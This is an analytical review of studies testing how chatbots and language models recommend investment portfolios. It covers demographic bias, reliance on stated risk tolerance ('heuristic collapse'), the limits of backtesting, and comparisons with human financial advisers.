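*Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study that tested the same issue with seven chatbots. The investor was always 30 years old, with $300,000, a low risk tolerance, an unemployed spouse and two children, and only race and gender changed. Meta AI recommended fewer stocks to women, DeepSeek told African American clients to hold no cash, and Gemini suggested seeing a professional instead of naming amounts. Risk tolerance never varied, so the study cannot show whether the chatbots respond to it, though it does show that they interpret the same "low" tolerance differently. Meta AI's gender effect runs in the opposite direction to Claude's in the Bond University experiment, and the 32-model study found no gender effect, so there is no sign of a bias that all models share.

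The chatbots' advice in the Georgia study also differed on risk capacity. Quartz (2026) reported that they recommended emergency savings of between $19,500 and $37,500 for a family with one income of $100,000. A family that follows the higher figure has $18,000 less to put in stocks than one that follows the lower figure, regardless of its risk tolerance.

### What kind of risk a bold client gets

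Under the Merton rule, a client's risk tolerance changes only how much they put in a diversified stock fund. Their risk tolerance gives them no reason to swap the fund for a handful of companies, because investors can diversify away the risk that one company does badly and cannot expect extra return for bearing it.

In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for clients aged 15, 30 or 50 who were unwilling to take many risks, willing to take some, or willing to take a lot. They ran each combination of chatbot, age and risk tolerance ten times, collecting 270 portfolios. The chatbots could recommend any investments, so the experiment shows which products they chose as well as how much they put in stocks.

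Winder and colleagues compared the portfolios with a Vanguard index fund that holds stocks from around the world. The chatbots recommended putting over 93% of the stock allocation in American companies, compared with 59% in the fund. They recommended putting more than half of the money in individual stocks or actively managed funds. The portfolios had higher fees than the index fund and gave more weight to technology companies and firms that sell non-essential consumer goods. The three stocks that investors had traded most in the previous three months accounted for up to 28% of the recommended investments, compared with 9% of the fund.

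Stated risk tolerance had a strong effect on these choices. The three heavily traded stocks made up as little as 0.67% of the portfolio for some cautious clients and as much as 38% for bold clients. All three chatbots also recommended more single stocks and active funds to bold clients, and the products they picked for these clients had higher fees. Age had a much weaker effect. Risk tolerance scored 0.19 and age 0.87 on a statistic where 0 means that a client characteristic explains all the differences between groups and 1 means that it explains none.

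Some of the extra risk that risk-tolerant clients took on therefore did not raise their expected returns. The share of stocks in their portfolios would not show this on its own.

However, comparing a portfolio with the benchmark cannot show whether it suited a particular client. The index fund holds only stocks, so on the usual measure it would be far too risky for the most cautious clients. Some of the risk scores are also misleading for them. Copilot put over 46% of cautious clients' money in the category that includes government bonds, and the study counted this as higher concentration in one sector. But a large holding of government bonds may be what an adviser should recommend to someone who wants to avoid losses. The findings on American stocks, popular companies and fees are more convincing, because those features are hard to defend for any client.

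The problem was smaller when the researchers told ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification and active management, although investors who know to ask for this probably need the advice least. The American share of stocks fell to about 80%, and the share of heavily traded stocks was no longer clearly different from the index fund's. Asking only to avoid management fees helped much less, and over 48% of the money stayed in single stocks or active funds.

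The original chatbots are long out of date. A later check with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the same kinds of excess risk and even more sector concentration, but newer models have replaced those two as well. Agliata and Hasso could not have detected the problem in 2026 models, because the three portfolios they offered as choices all consisted of diversified index funds.

### Whether the response is the right size

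These experiments show that models change their advice with a client's risk tolerance, generally recommending riskier portfolios to more tolerant clients. They also make it easy to compare models, since every model receives the same clients. They cannot show how much the advice should change.

GPT-4 changed its recommended stock share by 50 percentage points when the 30-year-old's risk tolerance changed from high to low. That is more than the robo-adviser's 35 points but less than the 75-point difference between Schwab's model portfolios for conservative clients (20% in stocks) and aggressive ones (95%), so whether GPT-4 adjusted too much or too little depends on the benchmark. Theory doesn't provide a single correct adjustment, because "high" and "low" don't correspond to particular levels of risk aversion. The right adjustment also depends on the client's future earnings.

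The same uncertainty limits what we can conclude when models disagree. If GPT recommends 30% in stocks and Claude recommends 60%, at most one has found the best portfolio for that client, but both recommendations may be defensible, just as two competent human advisers can differ. Disagreement is stronger evidence of a fault when we can see the reason for it and that reason is weak, as with Claude's riskier portfolios for education.

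Average effects can also hide the most important mistakes. Agliata and Hasso's example prompt describes Michael Anderson, a 28-year-old who calls his risk tolerance aggressive and needs a house deposit in five years. If risk capacity limits how much risk a client should take, his stated tolerance should make little difference. But the regression assumes that a change in tolerance multiplies the odds by the same amount for everybody, so it cannot show whether the models apply such a limit. Comparing aggressive and moderate clients with short horizons in the researchers' published data would be a better test.

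### Why good past returns do not make a portfolio suitable

Several of these studies also calculate how the recommended portfolios would have performed in the past. Fieberg and colleagues found in both of their papers that the portfolios did about as well as professionally managed benchmarks. This is some evidence that the models choose reasonable products, but very little evidence about whether the portfolio fits the client.

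For a 60-year-old with a high risk tolerance and five years to invest, GPT-4 recommended 63% in stocks, while the robo-adviser recommended 39%. GPT-4's portfolio earned 0.28 percentage points a month more, or about 3.4 points a year, which was one of its best results in the study. Fieberg and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to its greater exposure to the stock market. Because the market was rising, the portfolio could have earned more even if 63% in stocks was too much for someone with five years to invest.

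Adjusting for risk does not solve the problem. The usual adjustment is the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's average excess return by its volatility. In the notation of the Merton rule, a portfolio with a fraction k in stocks has an excess return of kμ and a volatility of kσ, so:

**Sharpe ratio = kμ / kσ = μ / σ**

In a portfolio of stocks and cash, the stock share cancels out of the Sharpe ratio. If the stocks have an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, the ratio is 0.28 whether the client holds 10% or 90% in stocks. Real portfolios contain bonds and different stock funds, so their ratios vary somewhat, but the ratio still mostly reflects the quality of the investments rather than the amount of risk. A model could swap the portfolios meant for cautious and bold clients, and its average Sharpe ratio would hardly change.

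Fieberg and colleagues tested GPT-4's portfolios on the 77 months up to May 2023, but the model's training data ran to September 2021 and so covered most of that period. GPT-4 could therefore favour funds and markets that had already done well. The researchers acknowledge that a real test of the advice would take 30 years, and that GPT-4's preference for American stocks might be costly in the long run.

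Winder and colleagues avoided this overlap by measuring returns for 18 months after they collected the advice. Over that period, the risk-adjusted returns of ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios did not differ significantly from those of the world index fund, and Copilot's were worse. The researchers think a boom in technology stocks probably helped the first two, in which case the concentration they criticise also improved the results. Eighteen months is too short to learn much about expected returns. With a volatility of 18% a year, the average annual return has a standard error of about 15 percentage points over 18 months, and still about 7 points over 77 months.

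Past prices are more useful for estimating what a client could lose. In Agliata and Hasso's menu, the portfolio with 60% in stocks had once fallen by 34% from its peak. A 60-year-old with $300,000 would lose $102,000 in the same fall. Whether the portfolio suits them depends on whether the remaining $198,000 would cover what they need in five years, and whether they would be willing to keep the portfolio after losing that much.

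## Experiments that measure which client facts decide the portfolio

A model can correctly adjust the stock share to a client's risk tolerance and still ignore almost everything else in the investor profile. Ross and Lo call this *heuristic collapse*, meaning that the advice depends almost entirely on one or two of the many facts the adviser received about the client. A single reply rarely reveals it, because 85% in stocks looks sensible for an aggressive client, and the explanation may mention the client's debts and children whether or not they affected the percentages. In April 2026, Ross and Lo published a method for detecting heuristic collapse from many replies, with results for four OpenAI models.

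### From 1,000 portfolios to the facts behind them

They first invented 1,000 clients by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which spreads the values of each fact evenly over its range and combines the values at random. Each of four levels of risk tolerance (conservative, moderate, moderately aggressive and aggressive) had about 250 clients, with a similar mix of ages, incomes and debts. Ages ran from 25 to 75, annual incomes from $15,000 to $920,000, savings from $0 to $8.2 million and debts from $0 to $2 million. The profiles also covered investment timeline, investment experience, dependants, education, marital status and goals such as retirement. No two numerical facts had a correlation above 0.07, so the effect of one was unlikely to be mistaken for the effect of another.

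Each model then acted as a financial adviser, choosing from 20 products and stating what percentage of the money should go into each and why. The products included savings accounts, government bonds, index funds, cryptocurrency and a college savings plan. Ross and Lo grouped them into seven asset classes for the analysis. They tested GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 (the full model, Mini and Nano).

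For each asset class, they fitted a *surrogate model*, a simple statistical model that predicts the recommended percentage from the client's facts. They tried ridge regression, which uses a weighted sum of the facts and discourages large weights, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts clients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the client is aggressive and whether they are over 50. To choose between the two models, they fitted each on four fifths of the clients, predicted the advice to the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted the advice to every client.

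The surrogate model gives each fact an importance score. In a random forest, the score reflects how much of the variation in the advice the questions about that fact explain. In a ridge regression, it is the size of the fact's weight. Dividing each score by the total gives importance shares that add up to 1, and these shares give a single measure:

**feature concentration = sum of the squared importance shares**

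With ten equally important facts, the feature concentration is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If one fact decides everything, it is 1.

Risk tolerance had an importance share of 0.882 in GPT-4o's stock recommendations. The reported concentration, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 0.780. Risk tolerance accounts for 0.778 of that, leaving about 0.002 for all the other facts combined, so none of them can have had a share above about 0.06.

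These numbers mean little unless the surrogate model predicts the advice well. The usual measure is R², the proportion of the variation in the advice that the surrogate explains. Importance shares add up to 1 even when R² is low. If a surrogate explained 10% of the variation in recommended cryptocurrency holdings, and risk tolerance had 90% of the importance, the concentration would be above 0.81. But risk tolerance would explain only about 9% of the variation, and the 90% left unexplained might come from chance or from combinations of facts that the surrogate missed. Ross and Lo therefore diagnose heuristic collapse only when both R² and concentration are high. For GPT-4o's stock recommendations, R² was 0.882, which happens to equal risk tolerance's share of the importance.

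### What decided the stock share

Risk tolerance was the most important fact for stocks in all four models, with and without web search.

| Model | Risk tolerance's importance for stocks | With required web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix tables, which don't match the 57% to 88% range that Ross and Lo give in their text.

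The newer models relied on risk tolerance much less than GPT-4o did. The squared share of risk tolerance, a lower bound on the concentration, fell from 0.78 for GPT-4o to 0.31 for GPT-5.4. The effect of model size is less clear. Nano, the smallest GPT-5.4 model, had the highest share of the GPT-5.4 models, but Mini's share was slightly below the full model's.

GPT-5.4 also used the client's finances more when recommending how much cash to hold. GPT-4o's cash recommendations depended mainly on risk tolerance, with a share of 82.4%, while the most important fact for GPT-5.4 was the client's liquid assets, at 29.8%. A cash reserve is one of the main ways an adviser can allow for risk capacity, so looking only at stock recommendations makes GPT-5.4 seem to ignore capacity more than it did.

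High concentration can also be sensible. GPT-4o's recommendations for tax-advantaged accounts had a concentration of 0.704 and an R² of 0.843, which meets the criteria for heuristic collapse. The deciding fact, with a share of 83.8%, was whether the client had an education goal. The menu included a college savings plan, so an adviser who recommended it to clients saving for college and to nobody else would get a similar score.

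### Required web search

Chatbots can often look things up online, so Ross and Lo repeated the experiment with a search tool. The model never searched when searching was optional, and it searched for 0.7% of clients when the prompt encouraged it. The researchers therefore required it to search for current interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions, none of which are facts about the client.

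Even so, risk tolerance's share of the stock decision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points in three of the models and rose from 53.5% to 62.5% in GPT-5.4 Mini. (The text reports a 16% increase in concentration for GPT-4o's stocks, but a top share of 80.8% is possible only if concentration fell.) The largest change was in GPT-4o's cash recommendations, where risk tolerance's share dropped from 82.4% to 42.1%.

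For most asset classes, R² fell along with concentration. Ross and Lo conclude that models with search drew on a broader set of client characteristics. But a lower R² means the client's facts predicted the advice less well, which would also happen if the percentages depended partly on which web pages the search returned. The GPT-5.4 result for cash fits their explanation better, because the share of liquid assets rose from 29.8% to 47.7%.

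Search also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients. The researchers measured the similarity of two portfolios by adding up the smaller of the two percentages for each product and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If one client has 60% in an index fund and 40% in a bond fund, and another has the reverse, the similarity is 80 / 120, or 0.67. With search, the average similarity between two clients rose from 0.36 to 0.43 for GPT-5.4, from 0.38 to 0.42 for Mini and from 0.33 to 0.42 for Nano. For GPT-5.4, that means two typical clients had about 60% of their money in the same products, up from about 53% without search.

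GPT-4o's average similarity stayed at 0.26. In an earlier version of the study, which tested only GPT-4o, Ross and Lo had reported that tool use made portfolios more alike. The later version did not reproduce that result for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o had the least similar portfolios of the four models, although it relied most on a single fact. Low similarity is weak evidence that a model considered more of the profile, because replacing an S&P 500 fund with one that covers the whole US stock market makes two portfolios look very different on the similarity measure but hardly changes the client's risk.

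Search had some benefits that had little to do with tailoring. GPT-4o's portfolios became more diversified, from the equivalent of about five equal holdings to nearly eight. Two other language models judged GPT-5.4's explanations to be more specific and thorough with search, although its portfolios became more alike. When comparing how well the reasoning fitted the client, the judges preferred the version with search in 37% of cases and had no preference in 60%.

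### How concentrated good advice would be

Ross and Lo's premise that sound advice never depends on a single fact is usually reasonable, but the Merton rule is an exception. Under this rule, the stock share for clients with no future income depends only on their risk aversion and on market conditions that are the same for everyone. A perfect adviser to 1,000 such clients would have a feature concentration of 1.

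Future earnings change this. In the earlier example, clients have $100,000 in savings, a risk aversion of 2, 4 or 8, and future income worth nothing, $100,000 or $300,000. Across those nine clients, risk aversion and future income have equal average effects on the correct stock share, so each has an importance share of 50% and the concentration is 0.5. Removing the three clients with $300,000 of future income raises risk aversion's importance share to about 76%, even though the adviser follows the same rule. An importance share therefore depends partly on how widely the researchers varied each fact.

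The clients' savings, ages and incomes varied very widely. A rule that took future earnings into account would treat a 25-year-old with $1,000 saved very differently from a 75-year-old with $1 million, which makes GPT-4o's 88.2% hard to defend. GPT-5.4's 55.3% is not obviously too high.

As another comparison, suppose an adviser recommended Schwab's model portfolios for the four risk levels (20%, 60%, 80% and 95% in stocks), but limited stocks to 20% for the quarter of clients with the shortest timeline, 1 to 5 years. If we count only each fact's average effect, risk tolerance's share would be about 55% and the timeline's about 45%. With a 60% limit, risk tolerance's share would be about 95%.

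GPT-5.4's share is close to what the strict limit would produce, but that does not show that it applied one, because other facts may account for the rest. GPT-4o's share for risk tolerance was 88.2%, and no other fact exceeded about 6%, so it could have applied at most a weak limit of this kind. Putting 60% in stocks is a large risk for somebody who may need all of the money within five years. GPT-4o's result also fits the finding by Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023) that GPT-4 was rather insensitive to the investment horizon.

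Importance shares also don't show whether a fact raises or lowers the recommended share of stocks. A model that recommended more stocks to people with large debts would score as well for using debt as one that recommended fewer. The measure doesn't account for whether a fact is relevant, either. An adviser who let marital status affect the stock share as much as risk tolerance would have a lower concentration than one who sensibly gave marital status little weight, and so would appear better. Concentration is lowest when every fact matters equally, which no competent adviser would aim for.

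The measured concentration also depends on the choice of surrogate. If one fact has twice the effect of another, a random forest gives it about four times the importance, because variation depends on squared effects, while ridge regression gives it twice the importance. With only those two facts, the concentration would be 0.68 with the random forest and 0.56 with ridge regression. Small differences in concentration between models or asset classes could therefore come from the statistical method. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is too large to explain this way.

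Models also tend to recommend round numbers. Without search, between 89% and 100% of the recommended percentages were multiples of 5, depending on the model. If a client's debt justified 2 percentage points less in stocks, a model that rounds to the nearest 5 would either leave the stock allocation unchanged or cut it by 5 points.

Because each client's facts were drawn independently, some of the clients were unrealistic. If the ages were evenly spread, about 70 of the 1,000 were 65 or older and had an investment timeline of more than thirty years. Others could have had an income of $15,000 and savings of $8.2 million. An adviser might reasonably ignore a 75-year-old's thirty-year timeline, or assume that the money was for heirs. Among real people, several facts that affect capacity tend to vary together, and their combined effect on the advice could be large even if each has a small effect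 alone. Ross and Lo recommend repeating the analysis with realistic profiles, for instance from the Survey of Consumer Finances.

### The dispute over stated risk tolerance

According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance in their study of 32 models and considered it broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory, which describes how to balance expected return against risk.

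Ross and Lo object that people report their risk tolerance unreliably, overstating it when markets have been rising and understating it after losses, so a portfolio that matches a client's stated tolerance may not match their actual tolerance. Their more fundamental objection is that suitability requires an adviser to consider both willingness and capacity to take risk, and that the models focus almost entirely on willingness.

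Portfolio theory supports a strong response to risk tolerance, but it doesn't support neglecting the client's finances. The basic Merton rule leaves them out only by assumption. The study of 32 models can't show whether models neglect risk capacity, because none of the listed differences between its clients were differences in capacity. Risk tolerance would have dominated the advice even if the models had handled capacity perfectly.

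Better evidence comes from Agliata and Hasso, who also varied the time horizon and income. Adding up the loss of fit for all nine facts gives a rough counterpart to importance shares:

| Model | Risk tolerance | Time horizon | The other seven facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% | 45% | 6% |

Two of the nine facts account for at least 94% of the total in every model, which would count as heuristic collapse by the definition above. Agliata and Hasso nevertheless call the weighting appropriate, because they think risk tolerance, horizon, goal and income should decide a portfolio. One of the two dominant facts bears directly on capacity, so the claim that models focus almost entirely on willingness does not fit these results.

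The less important facts still sometimes had noticeable effects. GPT 5.5's odds of choosing a riskier portfolio were ten times as high for a client with an income of $300,000 as for one with $50,000. They were about a fifth as high at age 62 as at 28, and 93% lower when the goal was a house deposit rather than retirement. These effects all go in sensible directions, and these facts have small shares because risk tolerance and the horizon affected the choice so strongly. But every client had $200,000 to invest and no stated debts, so the experiment could not test whether needing the money to repay a loan would affect the models' choices.

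Results are less favourable in studies that describe the client's finances in more detail. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* found that models neglected the household's balance sheet and followed retail financial advice rather than the prescriptions of academic finance. However, Choukhmane and colleagues found that the percentage of the portfolio a model recommended holding in stocks at different ages was broadly consistent with the theory of future earnings. That percentage fell less steeply with age than in a typical target-date fund, which moves from stocks to bonds as retirement approaches. These results suggest that models handle age better than debts and assets.

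Bakshi and colleagues found more evidence of this in their seven newer models. When clients gave the highest answer on willingness to take risk, the models recommended an average of 85% in stocks to those under 40 and 55% to those 60 or over. When clients gave the lowest answer, the models recommended few stocks or none to both age groups. Older age thus lowered the maximum for clients who wanted to take risk, but youth did not push cautious clients into stocks, much as a limit based on capacity for risk should work.

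Wealth had no similar effect. The recommended stock share rose by 6.4 to 6.9 percentage points for each step in willingness, whether the household was in the poorest, middle or richest third. This may be correct, since the Merton rule gives rich and poor clients the same stock share if they have the same risk aversion and the same ratio of future earnings to savings. How much of the money the household will need soon should matter, but the profiles listed only income, net worth and financial assets, with no repayment dates or planned spending. Ross and Lo varied how much their clients owed, but not when the debts fell due.

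## Comparisons with human advisers

A language model that picks a portfolio from two facts about a client falls short of an ideal adviser, but the human adviser the client would otherwise have seen might too. Several research groups have given the same invented clients to human advisers and to language models. Knowing how human advisers treat their clients helps in interpreting the results.

### How far human advisers tailor portfolios

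*Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment run in Germany in April 2015. The participants were 424 independent financial advisers and 450 members of the public who had correctly answered three questions about finance. Each participant saw profiles of five investors, each listing 14 characteristics, and stated how many euros of each investor's retirement savings should go into risky assets. Nobody earned a commission, so the answers should reflect the participants' beliefs rather than sales incentives.

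Both groups adjusted their advice in the directions that portfolio theory implies. They recommended more risk for investors with higher incomes, more wealth or less debt, and less risk for those who were older, more risk-averse or new to the stock market. Education and marital status had no systematic effect. Unlike both groups, some language models do not take debt into account.

Rumpf and colleagues found that professionals responded more than lay people to the investor's age and risk tolerance. Professionals also recommended about 4.5 percentage points less in risky assets on average. That gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences in how the two groups responded to the investor's characteristics and to their own.

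Participants could also tick the characteristics they considered applicable. Among professionals, 75% ticked age, 71% income, 69% risk tolerance, 64% the amount to invest and 44% debt on property. Yet the amount to invest had no effect on the professionals' recommendations, so human advisers, like language models, can call a fact relevant without adjusting the portfolio for it.

Participants also recommended more risk if they themselves were more tolerant of risk, expected higher returns or had riskier portfolios. Professionals' advice depended more on their own risk tolerance and income than lay people's advice did.

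According to Rumpf and colleagues, Foerster and colleagues (2017) found that advisers in Canada responded mainly to their clients' risk tolerance and age, but that differences between advisers explained one and a half times as much of the variation in portfolios as all recorded client characteristics together. Some of this could come from investors who are willing to take risks choosing advisers who are too. Experiments with invented clients rule that out because the researchers decide who advises whom.

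### The same ten clients for 190 advisers and nine models

In July 2026, King's College London described a study in the *Journal of Corporate Finance* that compared human advisers with language models. In the study, 190 professional advisers and nine models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier draft, set out the design but tested only two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite.

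The advisers worked in private banking in Western Europe, had about eleven years of experience on average and took the survey in late 2019 and early 2020. The clients were wealthy and aged 25 to 74, and their descriptions included details such as income, investment experience and lifestyle. Risk tolerance is not among the listed facts. Advisers and models had to estimate how much risk each client was willing to take. The study therefore tests how advice responds to a client's whole description and provides little evidence about how it responds to a stated risk tolerance. Portfolio 1 had the lowest risk and return and portfolio 7 the highest, with nearly equal steps between them.

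Most model configurations (a model combined with a particular prompt) chose safer portfolios than the advisers did and varied their choice less from client to client. These are separate faults. Suppose advisers choose portfolios 2, 4 and 6 for three clients, with higher numbers meaning more risk. A model that chooses 1, 3 and 5 is more cautious but varies its choice just as much, so moving every recommendation up by one portfolio would correct it. A model that chooses 3, 4 and 5 takes the same average risk as the advisers but varies its choice half as much. If the advisers are right, it gives the most cautious client too much risk and the most risk-tolerant client too little.

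The draft measured uniformity with Deming regression, which fits a line through pairs of human and model recommendations while allowing for random error in both. A slope of 1 would mean that the model's recommendation rises one step for each step the human's rises, but the slopes were below 1. The models also differed in average caution. Human advisers chose portfolio 3.68 on average. With a prompt that described only the client, GPT-4o's average was 0.19 steps lower and Gemini's was 1.15 steps lower.

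The published study covers more models, and its results are more mixed. Some newer models recommended more risk than the human advisers did, so language models are not uniformly cautious. One configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall distribution of human recommendations. This match doesn't show that the advice suited each client, because a model could choose each portfolio as often as the advisers did and still recommend the riskier ones to the wrong clients. The researchers recommend testing each model at the level of individual clients.

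The difference in dates may explain some of the gap. When the advisers answered, the European Central Bank's deposit rate was below zero, so safe investments returned very little. Interest rates later rose, and a model whose answers reflect the higher rates could reasonably recommend fewer stocks, unless expected stock returns had risen just as much. The draft's prompts also limited the models to stating their selection, so they could not work through the client's finances in writing.

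### What caution costs over twenty years

The King's researchers estimated what £100,000 would become after 20 years under different recommendations. The published amounts imply the growth rates in the table.

| Recommendation | Growth per year | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average human adviser, no fee | 4.27% | £230,700 |
| Average human adviser, 1% annual fee | 3.27% | £190,300 |
| Most cautious model configuration, no fee | 3.24% | £189,100 |

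Before fees, a client advised by the most cautious configuration ends up with about £41,600 (18%) less than a client of the average human adviser. A typical advice fee of 1% a year reduces this shortfall to about £1,200. The effect is large because the adviser charges the fee every year on the whole portfolio, including past gains. At any fee above 1.03%, even the most cautious configuration leaves the client with more money than the human adviser does. The other configurations have smaller shortfalls before fees, so they do so at lower fees.

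However, these estimates can't show which recommendation suited the client. They assume that riskier portfolios earn more, so an adviser who put all ten clients in portfolio 7 would beat both the humans and the models. In the draft, each step towards safety lowered expected return by about 1.07 percentage points a year and long-term volatility by only about 0.35 points. If those assumptions are right, nearly every long-term investor should choose the riskiest portfolio, and the human advisers, who averaged 3.68 out of 7, were also much too cautious.

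Long-term volatility also matters little to a client who needs the money in three years. But most of these clients probably had plenty of capacity for risk. Their average net worth was five times the average amount they had to invest, so a 30% fall in the portfolio would have cost a typical client about 6% of their wealth. For clients like these, a very safe portfolio is justified only if the client wants one. Such a portfolio could be sensible for someone investing their only savings, and King's College London cautions that the findings relate mainly to wealthy investors.

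### Advisers who project their own portfolios

Baeckström and Matkovskyy also looked for *projection*, advisers' tendency to recommend to clients what they hold themselves. The advisers held an average of 41% of their own portfolios in stocks and reported that their real clients held 28%. In the draft's estimates, an adviser whose own stock share was 31 percentage points higher than a colleague's had clients whose stock share was about 5 points higher. This link was weaker among older and more experienced advisers.

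The ten fictional clients provide a cleaner test because every adviser saw the same ones. Advisers with riskier personal portfolios were more likely to recommend the very risky portfolios, but their own holdings did not affect their safer recommendations in this way. An adviser's personal taste therefore has the most influence on advice to clients whose descriptions suggest a bold investor.

The researchers used two prompts to test whether models did the same. One described a human adviser, including age, experience and personal holdings, and told the model to answer as that adviser but disregard any bias from this background. The other described only the client. When given the adviser's profile, Gemini projected strongly despite the instruction, especially in its riskiest recommendations, while GPT-4o showed essentially no projection.

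Removing the adviser's profile stopped Gemini's projection but made its recommendations even more cautious, while GPT-4o's recommendations moved closer to those of the human advisers. People who consult a chatbot themselves have no reason to describe a financial adviser to it, so this projection should rarely affect them. It could affect clients of a firm whose software adds the adviser's details to each request.

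Models also have biases, and these may matter more than advisers' biases for the population as a whole. The personal tastes of 190 advisers partly cancel out, because some favour stocks and others avoid them. If millions of people consult one model with a bias towards caution, that bias affects the advice they all get.

### Swiss bankers, ChatGPT-4 and Bard

Hens and Nordlie (2024), in *How good are LLMs in risk profiling?*, compared advisers and models at an earlier step, assigning the client a risk profile. Bankers at one Swiss bank rated ten invented clients from 1 to 5 for their ability to take risk, giving each client 47 to 49 ratings. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard rated each client 16 times between 7 October and 25 November 2023. Newer models have since replaced both chatbots, so the study's results for models are mainly of historical interest.

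The chatbots' and bankers' average ratings usually differed by less than one point. Hens and Nordlie report no significant difference for half of the clients. When they tested each chatbot separately, ChatGPT-4 differed significantly from the bankers on four clients and Bard on two.

The ratings may have differed even though the tests found no significant difference. If the bankers' ratings of a client had a standard deviation of 1 and the chatbot's had one of 0.5, the averages would have to differ by roughly half a point for the tests to detect it reliably. Hens and Nordlie translate ratings into portfolios that range from 0% stock for a rating of 1 to 100% for a rating of 5. Each rating point adds 25 percentage points of stock, so half a point adds 12.5.

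They also calculated how much the differences would matter to clients. They assumed that the bankers' average rating was correct, that stocks return 5 percentage points more than a safe investment, and that the volatility of stocks is 20%. The Merton rule then gives the risk aversion that would make the bankers' stock share optimal. With that risk aversion, a different stock share costs the client:

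**annual loss = 0.025 × (difference in stock share)² / correct stock share**

The bankers gave one client an average rating of 3.2, and the chatbots gave the same client 4.4. These ratings correspond to 55% and 85% in stocks. If 55% is the correct share, the client following the chatbots' advice would lose 0.025 × 0.3² / 0.55, or about 0.4% a year. If the correct share were 12.5%, the same 30-point error would lose the client 1.8% a year, because a client who should hold so little stock must be very averse to risk.

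The median loss was 0.12% a year for Bard and 0.11% for ChatGPT-4, compared with about 1% for the total cost of advice from a Swiss private bank. But the worst answer, from Bard, would have cost the client 3.12% a year, and someone who asks the question only once could get that answer even though the median loss is low.

The chatbots' explanations were weaker than their ratings. The chatbots relied on general principles, such as that young people have a long time to recover from losses, and had difficulty weighing the parts of a client's finances together. This may be why they rated an engineering student higher than the bankers did. Bard also invented facts about the student, including a stable income and a willingness to buy cryptocurrency. Hens and Nordlie conclude that the chatbots could provide a second opinion but could not replace bankers. But they analysed only the chatbots' explanations,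 so the study does not show that the bankers reasoned any better.

The bankers' ratings differed from one another more than either chatbot's ratings varied over the seven weeks. For two of the ten clients, the bankers' ratings covered the whole scale from 1 to 5. Under the study's conversion of ratings into portfolios, one banker would have put all of the client's money in safe investments and another would have put it all in stocks.

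### Why models can look both more and less responsive

Baeckström and Matkovskyy found that most models respond less to stated risk tolerance than human advisers do, which is compatible with the strong responses of GPT-4 and the newer models that Bakshi and colleagues tested.

Bakshi and colleagues gave the models an explicit number for willingness to take risk, whereas in the other study the models had to infer wealthy clients' attitudes to risk from descriptions of their lives. A model that relies mainly on the number will respond strongly when it gets one and may treat clients much alike when it does not. Human advisers have practice at judging people who have not rated themselves.

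The range of clients also affects the comparison. On a willingness scale, 0 means a client refuses all risk and 10 means the client accepts as much as possible. Ten clients of a private bank may differ much less from one another, and a menu of seven portfolios allows only whole-step changes. Researchers can compare the responsiveness of a model and a human only if they give both the same clients and the same scale, so the results of Bakshi and colleagues cannot be compared with human results from another study.

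Even when a model and human advisers see identical clients, which one looks more responsive to risk tolerance can depend on the statistic. For example, human advisers might add an average of 10 percentage points of stock for each step in a client's risk tolerance, with individual recommendations varying around that average by a standard deviation of 20 points. A model might add only 5 points per step, with no variation around that rule. If risk tolerance has a standard deviation of one step among the clients, its correlation with the recommended stock share is 10 / √(10² + 20²), or 0.45, for the humans and 1 for the model. The model then looks more than twice as responsive by correlation, even though its recommended stock share changes half as much per step.

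Human advisers often recommend different portfolios to clients they see as equally risk tolerant. In the draft by Baeckström and Matkovskyy, the correlation between the portfolio an adviser recommended and the risk tolerance the adviser perceived in the client was 0.40, so perceived tolerance accounts for about 16% of the variation in portfolios. That leaves 84% for other facts about the client and differences between advisers. Ross and Lo could predict 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's stock recommendations from the client's facts. Part of this gap comes from comparing many people with one model. Consistency raises a model's correlation or importance share, whereas a slope, such as the one in the Deming regression, measures how much the advice changes with risk tolerance.

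Studies also differ in which models and people they compare. Gemini 2 Flash-Lite is a lightweight model, and Fieberg and colleagues found that larger models responded more to the client than smaller ones. The German professionals responded more strongly to risk tolerance than lay people did. A model could therefore be less responsive than a professional but more responsive than the friend many people would ask instead.

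### Why matching a human adviser does not make advice suitable

Human advice is a useful benchmark because many clients would otherwise pay for it, but where the usual advice is wrong, a model can match it closely and still be wrong. Advisers and models may agree because both follow the same rules of thumb, which would fit the results of *One Advisor for the Whole World?*.

Human advisers can make serious mistakes. Rumpf and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mullainathan and colleagues (2012) sent trained "mystery shoppers" to financial advisers. The advisers went along with clients who chased past returns, and they steered even clients with cheap passive portfolios towards expensive actively managed funds. Commissions may not be the only cause, because Linnainmaa and colleagues (2021) found that advisers also bought expensive funds and chased returns with their own money, even after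 they had left the industry. Advice given without commissions, as in the German experiment, therefore still reflects advisers' mistaken beliefs.

Averaging over many advisers reduces only the errors that differ between them. If half of the bankers rate a client too high and half too low, the average can be right. But if all of them overestimate how much risk students can take, the average is wrong by the same amount, and Hens and Nordlie's calculation would count a chatbot's more accurate rating as a loss to the client.

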